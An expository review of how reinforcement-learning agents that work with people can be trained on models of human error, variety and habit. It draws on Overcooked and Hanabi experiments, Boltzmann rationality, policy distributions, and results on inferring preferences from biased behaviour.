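# Modelling varied human behaviour for reinforcement-learning agents that work with people

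## Why agents trained without people fail with people

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, which its designers define so that a higher total means better performance. Over many attempts, a training algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Researchers also want to use it for agents that work alongside people, such as household robots or self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers.

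Training takes a great many attempts, which are much easier to run when software plays every part than when a person has to play one. Most agents meant to work with people therefore train without them, often with copies of themselves as partners. They learn to coordinate very well with the copies but often do badly with people, because people make mistakes, differ from one another, change what they do and act at their own speed. One response is to build models of human behaviour and use them in training.

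### The partner as part of the environment

The usual mathematical description of a task for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the current state and the action are known. A second decision-maker turns the process into a game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the two-player cooperative Markov game as

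$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R, \rho_0, H \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions open to each player, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states and $H$ the length of the game in timesteps. $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b)$ is the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and its partner does $b$. Both players receive the same reward $R(s,a,b)$, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The expected total reward, or return, belongs to a pair of policies and never to one policy alone:

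$$S(\pi_c, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_c,\; b_t \sim \pi_p .$$

The agent controls only $a$. From its side the partner's action is one more cause of what happens next, on a level with friction or a slippery floor. Suppose the partner follows a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the partner type: the hidden features, such as skill, habits and preferences, that decide which policy this partner follows. Averaging the game's transition over the partner's policy gives the effective transition probability that the agent faces:

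$$P_\theta(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The reward averages in the same way. For a fixed $\theta$, the result is an ordinary single-agent problem, which reinforcement learning can try to solve. The solution is the best response to that partner, the policy $\pi$ that maximises $S(\pi, \pi_\theta)$. A best response to a mix of partners maximises the average of $S$ over the mix.

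Replacing one person with another leaves $\mathcal{T}$ unchanged, because the room and the objects are the same, but it changes $P_\theta$. An agent that trained with one partner has, in effect, learned the wrong dynamics for another. Because $\theta$ is not in the state $s$, the agent can only guess the right dynamics from what the new partner does. In their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) make the more general point that the next state depends on everyone's joint action, so the environment is not Markovian from the position of any one agent.

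### Two places to hand over a cup

The simplest case in which this matters is a robot that has to hand a cup to a person at one end of a table or the other. Both ends are equally good. The robot and the person each pick an end without seeing the other's choice, and they get a reward of 1 if they pick the same end and 0 if they don't.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners. At first, the copies choose an end at random. By chance, a few more handovers succeed at the first end, so both copies choose it more often. Handovers there then succeed even more often, and by the time training finishes, both copies always go there. The agent scores 100% with itself, but if 60% of people use the first end, it scores 60% with people.

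Always using the first end is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if both partners follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) paraphrases his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. A second training run could just as easily have settled on the other end. That agent would also score 100% with itself, but 40% with people and 0% with the first agent. Cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately, exposes this problem, while self-play hides it. If half of all runs settle on each end, the average cross-play score is 50%, even though every run scores 100% in self-play.

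The first-end agent succeeds 60% of the time, and no rule that ignores the individual does better with this population. Whether an agent that adapts to each person can do better depends on how individual choices produce that 60%. If six people in ten always use the first end and the other four always use the second, one handover is enough to learn a person's habit, and the agent can average 96% over ten handovers with the same person. If every person instead picks the first end at random six times in ten, past handovers don't help the agent predict the next one, and it can't average more than 60%.

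### The same failure in larger games

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies zero-shot coordination, which means working well from the first encounter with a partner never met in training. In its opening example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so choosing one of them yields about 0.11 points on average. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger could predict. Self-play maximises an agent's score with a copy of itself, which rules out the 0.9 lever. The self-play agents settled on a 1-point lever, earned the full point in training, and failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

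Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints by naming a colour or a rank. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports the same problem in a much smaller toy version of Hanabi, where thirty self-play runs divided between incompatible conventions and agents from different sides miscoordinated.

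Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent whose training had randomly relabelled the card colours, so that the partners could not agree on a private meaning for any particular colour. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other. The self-play agent was one of the better ones, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but its ability to work with those agents did not carry over to people.

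People have conventions of their own, and their effect can be measured in Hanabi. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the exact probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared it with how often the cards actually failed. In pairs of people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. When people played with AI partners, plays failed 16.4 points less often than predicted, and in simulated pairs of rule-based agents they failed 0.6 points more often. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so the difference would probably be smaller for casual players. Plays also fail less often than predicted when a partner simply hints at playable cards. Even so, much of human play relies on meanings that an agent cannot get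 from the rules.

### Overcooked

Most of the experiments on this subject use a different game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can in a limited time. At each timestep, each cook can move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for it to cook, tip it onto a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

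The difficulty comes from the floor plan. There are five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to part of the job, so that the pair do best when each does what is quickest from their side.
- Coordination Ring is a circular corridor in which both cooks have to travel the same way round or get in each other's way.
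- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, and neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is not obvious: passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

By the count of Zhang and colleagues, more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

### The founding experiment

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Self-play had achieved its great successes in competitive games, and they wanted to test their suspicion that competition had hidden a weakness in the method.

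In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent can then look for the policy $\pi^*$ with the best worst case. Write $U(\pi,\sigma)$ for its expected payoff against an opponent's policy $\sigma$, and $v$ for the highest payoff it can guarantee. Then

$$U(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge v = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma'} U(\pi, \sigma') \quad \text{for every } \sigma .$$

Self-play finds such a policy if it converges. A human opponent may play in ways the agent never met in training, but no mistake by the opponent can push the agent below $v$. There is no such guarantee when rewards are shared. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees in which the agent moves first and the human second. In the competitive tree, the agent goes right, expecting 3 points, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left, expecting the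 human to pick the branch worth 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst outcome on the tree. Teams of people and self-play agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the agents' individual skill.

They used self-play and population-based training to train agents without people. In population-based training, several agents train with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. They also wrote a planner that computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned based on what the partner did.

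To train agents with a model of people, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout and split the recordings in half. From each half they made a program that imitates human play, using behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the actions recorded from people. One clone served as a training partner and the other, the human proxy, took the place of people in the tests, so no agent could train with the exact partner it would later face. To train the human-aware agent, they built the first clone into the environment and treated its actions as part of the dynamics, as in the effective transition formula. The agent started in self-play and moved gradually to playing with the clone.

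In simulation, over games of 400 timesteps, the self-play and population-trained agents did very well with themselves and drastically worse with the human proxy. They struggled to match even the first clone playing in the agent's seat. The human-aware agent did much better. Some drop was unavoidable, because the proxy is a weaker cook than a trained agent, and Carroll and colleagues had a way to estimate how much. They trained another agent directly with the proxy as a "gold standard", an approximation to the best response. With $\pi_{sp}$ for the self-play agent and $\pi_h$ for the human or proxy, the loss splits into

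$$S(\pi_{sp},\pi_{sp}) - S(\pi_{sp},\pi_h) = \Big[S(\pi_{sp},\pi_{sp}) - \max_{\pi} S(\pi,\pi_h)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\pi} S(\pi,\pi_h) - S(\pi_{sp},\pi_h)\Big].$$

The left bracket is the number of points lost to human play even when the agent is ideally matched to its partner. The right bracket is the further loss when the agent's policy is suited to a different partner, which better training can remove. The cup-handing agent at the first end loses 40 points in the left bracket and none in the right, while its counterpart at the second end loses 40 and 20. In Overcooked, the gold standard scored lower than self-play agents paired with themselves, and self-play agents paired with the proxy scored well below the gold standard. Weak human play therefore explained only part of the gap.

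Results were similar for the planner, which was practical on only two layouts. It worked well when given the exact proxy it would face, but when given the slightly different training clone, it got stuck in loops and scored very poorly. A wrong model of the partner can badly hurt performance when the agent relies on it completely.

Sixty people then played through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$), and the human-aware agent earned more than agents trained by self-play ($p = 0.01$) or population-based training ($p < 0.01$). It scored highest on three layouts and about the same as the better of the other two agents on the remaining two. In some cases, a person and the human-aware agent scored higher than two people playing together.

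The effect was weaker with people than in simulation, and it depended partly on which games were counted. The analysis excluded games in which players made no effort at the task and mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant ($p = 0.06$), though the advantage over population-based training remained significant. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning how to work with the self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. The clones also imitated people poorly on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

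The agents' failures are at least as convincing as the statistics. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had only ever used the top pot. People used both, so the agent waited for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it acted as if traffic flowed in one direction for each part of the job, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to go in the direction the person had chosen.

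A rival explanation is that a clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it exposes the learning agent to more situations, human or not. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should provide some of the same variety and did not help. They granted that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and proposed testing this by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues later found that self-play across many generated kitchens does improve cooperation with people. Zhang and colleagues trained agents this way on a task much like the cup handover, in which two players must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped with new goal positions but still lost reward when the partner was new.

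### Later tests

Later work supports the basic finding. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) also describes self-play agents as overfitting to their training partners and generalising poorly to people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents from several newer methods, and the human-agent teams generally still scored lower than teams of agents. The paper attributes this to the players' uneven experience of the game.

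Cross-play between agents has improved much more. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write the policy as a computer program and refine it by testing it against itself. On one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the original game, ordinary self-play agents earn 154 with themselves and −55 with agents from other runs. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 138 with themselves and 137 with programs from other runs. As with the 0.9 lever, they gave up a little of the score with themselves for a much higher score with strangers. But those strangers were programs written by the same model. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between runs necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unseen partners. The closest they came to testing with people was with Hanabi programs that imitate human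 play or follow human conventions.

### Error, variety, change and speed

Four difficulties separate a person from a copy of the agent: error, variety, change and speed. The effective transition formula accounts for all of these except speed.

People make errors, so $\pi_\theta$ gives weight to actions that earn less than the best one. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when the person should add an onion to a half-full pot and leave the finished soup to the agent. But the person is standing next to the dishes and will probably pick one up. An agent that expects the person to make the best move also goes for a dish, so nobody fetches the onion.

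People also vary, so $\theta$ differs from one person to the next, as with the two ends of the table. They also change their behaviour during play. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stand clear. When $\pi_\theta$ changes, $P_\theta$ changes too. This non-stationarity makes the probabilities the agent has learned go out of date.

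The formula gives each player exactly one action per timestep, which hides the problem of speed. Carroll and colleagues traced much of their joint planner's trouble with the human proxy to timing, because its plans assumed optimal movement and human play was much slower.

Zhou and colleagues give an overlapping list of four challenges from an engineering perspective, without a separate entry for human error. They study what they call human-cyber-physical systems, which join people, software and machines, as in traffic control or a smart factory. One challenge is non-stationarity due to human intervention. People keep acting on the system while it runs, and the reward changes with people's needs because human experts define it. Another is the diversity of human behaviour across geographies, cultures and beliefs. They say researchers usually model this behaviour without considering how machines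 change it. A third, "complex heterogeneity", covers differences among people's roles, sensors and software, and differences in timing, since decisions fall at unequal intervals.

Their remaining challenge is scale, which is absent from two-player games. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of participants. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions per timestep, and ten cooks would have about 60 million.

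## Models of human error

To learn to work with people who make mistakes, an agent needs a training partner whose policy $\pi_\theta$ makes similar mistakes. One way to get such a policy is to record people and imitate them. Another, which needs little or no human data, is to start from the reward and assume how people fall short of the best play (their suboptimality).

### Boltzmann rationality

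The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with probability rising exponentially in the action's value. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward a person can expect after doing $a$ in state $s$. The probability of each action is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the modelled people choose the best action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

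Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and 5, and $\beta = 1$. Dividing every term by $e^{10}$ leaves weights of 1, $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, which add up to about 1.375. The person therefore picks the best action about 73% of the time, the second-best 27% and the worst 0.5%, so small mistakes are much more common than large ones. With $\beta = 5$, the person picks the best action 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities of the three actions are 40%, 36% and 24%.

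The formula also follows from an account of limited effort, which Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use to model people who review an assistant's suggestions. Let $q$ be the probabilities with which someone would act without thinking, and $U(a)$ the value of each action. Thinking lets the person move to better probabilities $p$, but at a cost that grows with the distance from $q$:

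$$\max_p \; \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\kappa} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(a) \propto q(a)\, e^{\kappa U(a)} .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $q$ gives every action the same probability, the solution is the Boltzmann formula, with the effort parameter $\kappa$ in place of $\beta$. An uneven $q$ can represent a habit. If the second-best action in the example is twenty times as likely by default as either of the others, its probability rises from 27% to 88%. But the designer would have to know each person's defaults in advance.

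### Why random noise misses habits

Under the plain Boltzmann formula, each choice depends only on the current state. In the example, the probability that a person makes the second-best choice ten times in a row is $0.268^{10}$, or about 2 in a million, but a person with a fixed habit makes that choice every time. An agent that relies on the formula learns nothing from those ten choices and still assigns the second-best choice a 27% probability the eleventh time.

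Adjusting $\beta$ does not help much. No positive $\beta$ can make a worse action more likely than a better one, and in this example none gives the second-best action a probability above 38%. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets $\beta$ vary with the state, so that a person can be careful in some states and careless in others, but the same ceiling applies in each state. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, notes that the usual noise model also leaves out differences between people, settings and moments.

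*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A for the last four days. If the agent already knows that the person's goal is to reach the office quickly, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day.

### Randomness over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action. In effect, a person draws one policy at random and then sticks to it:

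$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before, but now each action is evidence about which policy the person has. The prediction for the next action averages over the policies that remain plausible:

$$p(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid \text{history})\, d\pi .$$

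For a much smaller version, suppose 99 people in 100 follow the Boltzmann formula in the three-action example and the other always takes the second-best action. After a person takes the second-best action once, the probability that they always do so is only 4%. After four times in a row it is 66%, and after ten it is above 99.9%.

The full distribution also needs a starting weight for each policy that doesn't depend on reward. Laidlaw and Dragan give more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, because past actions are little help in predicting a person who makes a fresh random choice each time. This strong preference for consistency predicted people's behaviour better than a weaker one on all three Overcooked layouts they tested.

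A game like Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the game state and a list of 1,000 random numbers as input, and each list determines one policy. Training rewards the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. The researchers then sampled 50,000 policies, ran each one for a game, and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. The method requires a known reward but no human data.

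Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy did no better than random guessing on any of the three layouts. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had learned from other recordings of people in the same kitchens. Pauses explain part of the Boltzmann model's failure, since people stand still on most timesteps. When those timesteps were left out, the model's predictions improved but were still worse than those of the policy distribution and behaviour cloning.

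Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from the policy distribution. These agents scored consistently better than agents trained with a Boltzmann partner, and came close to the human-aware agent trained with a clone. But the test partner was a human proxy, so the benefit with real people is still unknown. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made surprisingly little difference, although the model's main advantage is that it can predict later actions from earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are hard to train. It is also possible that most of the benefit came from practising with many different policies. The distribution gives little weight to low-scoring policies, so it may fit beginners poorly.

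### Errors that follow from human limits

The policy distribution represents consistent mistakes but does not explain them. Computational rationality, a theory from cognitive science, explains them as the result of people doing the best they can with limited memory, attention and time, and with the beliefs they can form within those limits.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, express many such limits as changes to one equation. A perfect player can work out the value $V(s)$ of every state by repeating the Bellman update,

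$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $P$ gives the chance of each next state, $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way:

- Replacing the maximum with an exponentially weighted average produces Boltzmann rationality.
- Distorting $P$ produces false beliefs about how the world works. In the illusion of control, a person overrates likely outcomes. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, for example, turns an 80% chance into 94%.
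- Reshaping $r$ can produce loss aversion, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain.
- Lowering $\gamma$, or stopping after a fixed number of updates, produces short-sightedness.

A model that strictly limits how far ahead people plan would underestimate their ability. A soup in Overcooked takes 20 timesteps to cook, so a player who could plan only ten steps ahead would find no reason to fill the pot. More realistic models assume that people plan a few steps in detail and use past experience to estimate what comes after.

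Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model of this kind to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The model combines several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A small network sets each planner's weight in each situation. In traffic scenes outside its training data, the model's top prediction matched the pedestrian's action 64.7% of the time and the driver's 71.8%. A standard model with unlimited foresight matched them 54.9% and 62.9% of the time.

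Letting foresight vary from moment to moment accounted for some of the improvement. When the weights stayed fixed through each episode, accuracy was 61.7% and 67.5%. Near a vehicle, the model shifted towards shorter planning for pedestrians but longer for drivers, so designers cannot assume that danger makes people plan less far ahead. Behaviour cloning was still more accurate than any of these models, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The case for modelling human limits is therefore strongest where designers lack recordings of the task or want to know why people act as they do.

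### Forgetting and false beliefs

People can also act sensibly on a wrong belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who forgets. The simulated person moves through a T-shaped maze with an object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom. A matching object marks the correct arm at the top, and finishing faster earns a higher reward. The person sees only the nearby squares, so they must look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct arm.

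At every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. The person forms a belief about the goal from the surviving memories and takes the best action given that belief. With $\theta = 0.4$, a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps. If the person starts with four sightings, the chance that at least one survives is 62%.

Reinforcement learning produced sensible behaviour for each level of memory. With perfect memory, the simulated person glanced at the object and went straight to the goal. At $\theta = 0.4$ they lingered to see the object more times, and at $\theta = 0.7$ they sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. With no memory at all, they guessed an arm without looking. An observer who knows where the goal is would see the lingering and the return trips as mistakes.

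An assistant watching this person sees the actions but neither the memories nor $\theta$. Tracking every possible memory would take far too long, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. It keeps a limited set of candidate values for $\theta$, and for each candidate a set of simulated memories. The filter updates them from each action as follows:

1. It adds what the person has just seen to every simulated memory, then deletes sightings at random at the candidate's rate.
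2. It computes the belief that each simulated memory implies.
3. It looks up the probability that a person with that belief and that $\theta$ would take the observed action, using policies computed in advance.
4. It multiplies the weight of each memory by this probability, and the weight of each candidate by the average over its memories.
5. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the filter gives equal weight to $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.7$ when the person reaches the top of the maze and turns back. Someone with perfect memory would turn back with a probability of, say, 2%. Under $\theta = 0.7$, 90 of 100 simulated memories no longer contain the object. Turning back is 80% likely given those memories and 2% likely given the other ten, which averages to 72%. The weight on $\theta = 0.7$ therefore rises from 50% to 97%, and nearly all of that weight is now on the simulated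 memories without the object, so the assistant can infer from one action both that the person is forgetful and that they have just forgotten the object.

In simulation, the average error in the estimate of $\theta$, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay silent, give a reminder for a small penalty or recommend an action for a larger one. It rarely helped simulated people with good memories, reminded those who were moderately forgetful, and recommended actions to those who would forget a reminder at once. The simulated people forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed, and the filter knew the rules of the maze. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover $\theta$ when the memory model is right, but it didn't test whether human memory fits that model.

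### How an error model changes the best response

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. A joint plan earns 10 points if the person complies and nothing otherwise, while a safe plan earns 6 whatever the person does. If the person complies with probability $p$, the joint plan earns $10p$ on average, so it is better than the safe plan only when $p$ is above 60%.

Boltzmann rationality nearly always favours the joint plan. If the person is also choosing between 10 points and nothing, $\beta = 1$ gives a 99.995% probability that they follow the plan, and any $\beta$ above about 0.04 gives more than 60%. The formula makes an error that loses many points look almost impossible, but high stakes do not help a person who has forgotten the plan or never noticed it.

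An inaccurate estimate of $p$ lowers the agent's average score only if it falls on the wrong side of 60%. An agent that estimates compliance at 90% still picks the right plan if the true rate is 70%. If the true rate is 50%, the agent averages 5 points instead of 6. The opposite mistake, estimating 50% when the true rate is 90%, lowers the average by 3 points. As with the cup handover, one refusal is a reason to switch to the safe plan only if it reflects a lasting habit.

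The person's error can also make a detour the best route. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes someone who asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant but cannot resist a doughnut shop on the way. The paper models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$. Suppose $k = 1$, the doughnut is worth 6, and the vegan meal, which comes three steps later, is worth 10. Six steps before the doughnut, their discounted values are $6/7 \approx 0.86$ and $10/10 = 1$, so the person prefers the meal. One step before the doughnut, the values are $6/2 = 3$ and $10/5 = 2$, so the person takes over the driving. A car that predicts this can choose a route that is two steps longer and avoids the shop. The person may accept the detour, because saving two steps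 isn't worth the trouble of taking over.

The chance of compliance can also depend on the plan itself. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, a person accepts a suggestion with a probability that rises with its benefit and falls with the difficulty of checking it:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}} .$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the benefit, $d$ is the size of the proposed change, $g$ converts size into difficulty, and $\rho$ sets how much difficulty puts the person off. With $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, a benefit equal to $d$ and a difficulty of $d^2$, changes of size 1, 2 and 3 have acceptance rates of 62%, 50% and 18%, and average gains of 0.62, 1.00 and 0.55. The middle change has the highest average gain, although the person is more likely to accept the smallest and would benefit most from the largest. Zhu and colleagues tested their planner only on simulated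 users.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers people who count information twice because they treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on what they already know. If the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, it is better to withhold the advice. Designers can also train an agent with partners that have human biases, which improved results in Overcooked according to *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI ad hoc Teamwork*.

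### Goals or biases

In the doughnut example, the car is given the passenger's true preference, the vegan meal. Someone who only saw the passenger stop for a doughnut might conclude that the passenger likes doughnuts. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a person's reward from their behaviour, so it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot do this. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for all the person's reasoning and biases and turns the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward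 at all. The passenger's stop fits each of these accounts equally well:

- The passenger wants a doughnut and acts rationally.
- The passenger wants a vegan meal and gives in to temptation.
- The passenger wants nothing and acts on reflex.
- The passenger hates doughnuts and always does the opposite of what would satisfy them.

More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's entire policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Any such program also contains enough to produce the policy, and a few more lines can then define a person who is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or one who wants nothing. These absurd accounts are therefore about as short as any explanation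 can be. A realistic account has to specify many particular biases and is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally. Program length also does not distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and cannot get all of them from observation. People routinely make such assumptions about one another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs, showing that behaviour only partly reveals how someone thinks the world works. Results that look more hopeful usually assume the planner, the rule by which people choose their actions. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review,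 cites a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works in new ones, but the proof takes this rule as given.

A known, shared score makes the problem much easier. In Overcooked, any play that delivers fewer soups than possible counts as error. To coordinate, the agent only has to predict what the person will do, not why. This still assumes that people want a high score, but Carroll and colleagues had to exclude games in which players made no effort.

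A household robot has no such score. Suppose someone leaves the dishes on the counter every night. The robot should leave the dishes alone if the person likes to wash up in the morning, but put them away if the person keeps forgetting. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so predicting it perfectly would not be enough to determine which response is right.

### The cost of a wrong error model

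Inferring a person's goals therefore depends on an error model that may be wrong. Chan and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model in simulation, where they knew the true reward. They generated behaviour with a particular bias and inferred the reward as if the person were Boltzmann-rational. The result could be worse than keeping the initial guess. In one small grid, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the modest reward is nearly as good as the large one.

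An approximate model recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength worked better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than optimal behaviour, if the observer models the bias correctly. They simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew how far ahead this driver planned could rule out about half of the possible preferences.

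Large errors in the model can thus be very harmful, but small ones are not necessarily so. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, the true human policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. But their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

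They also identify a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch them to vanilla. With $\theta^*$ as the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ as the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ as the human policy and $\tilde\pi$ as the assumed one,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

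where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The average error in the reward can then grow no faster than in proportion to the average error in the human model, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be.

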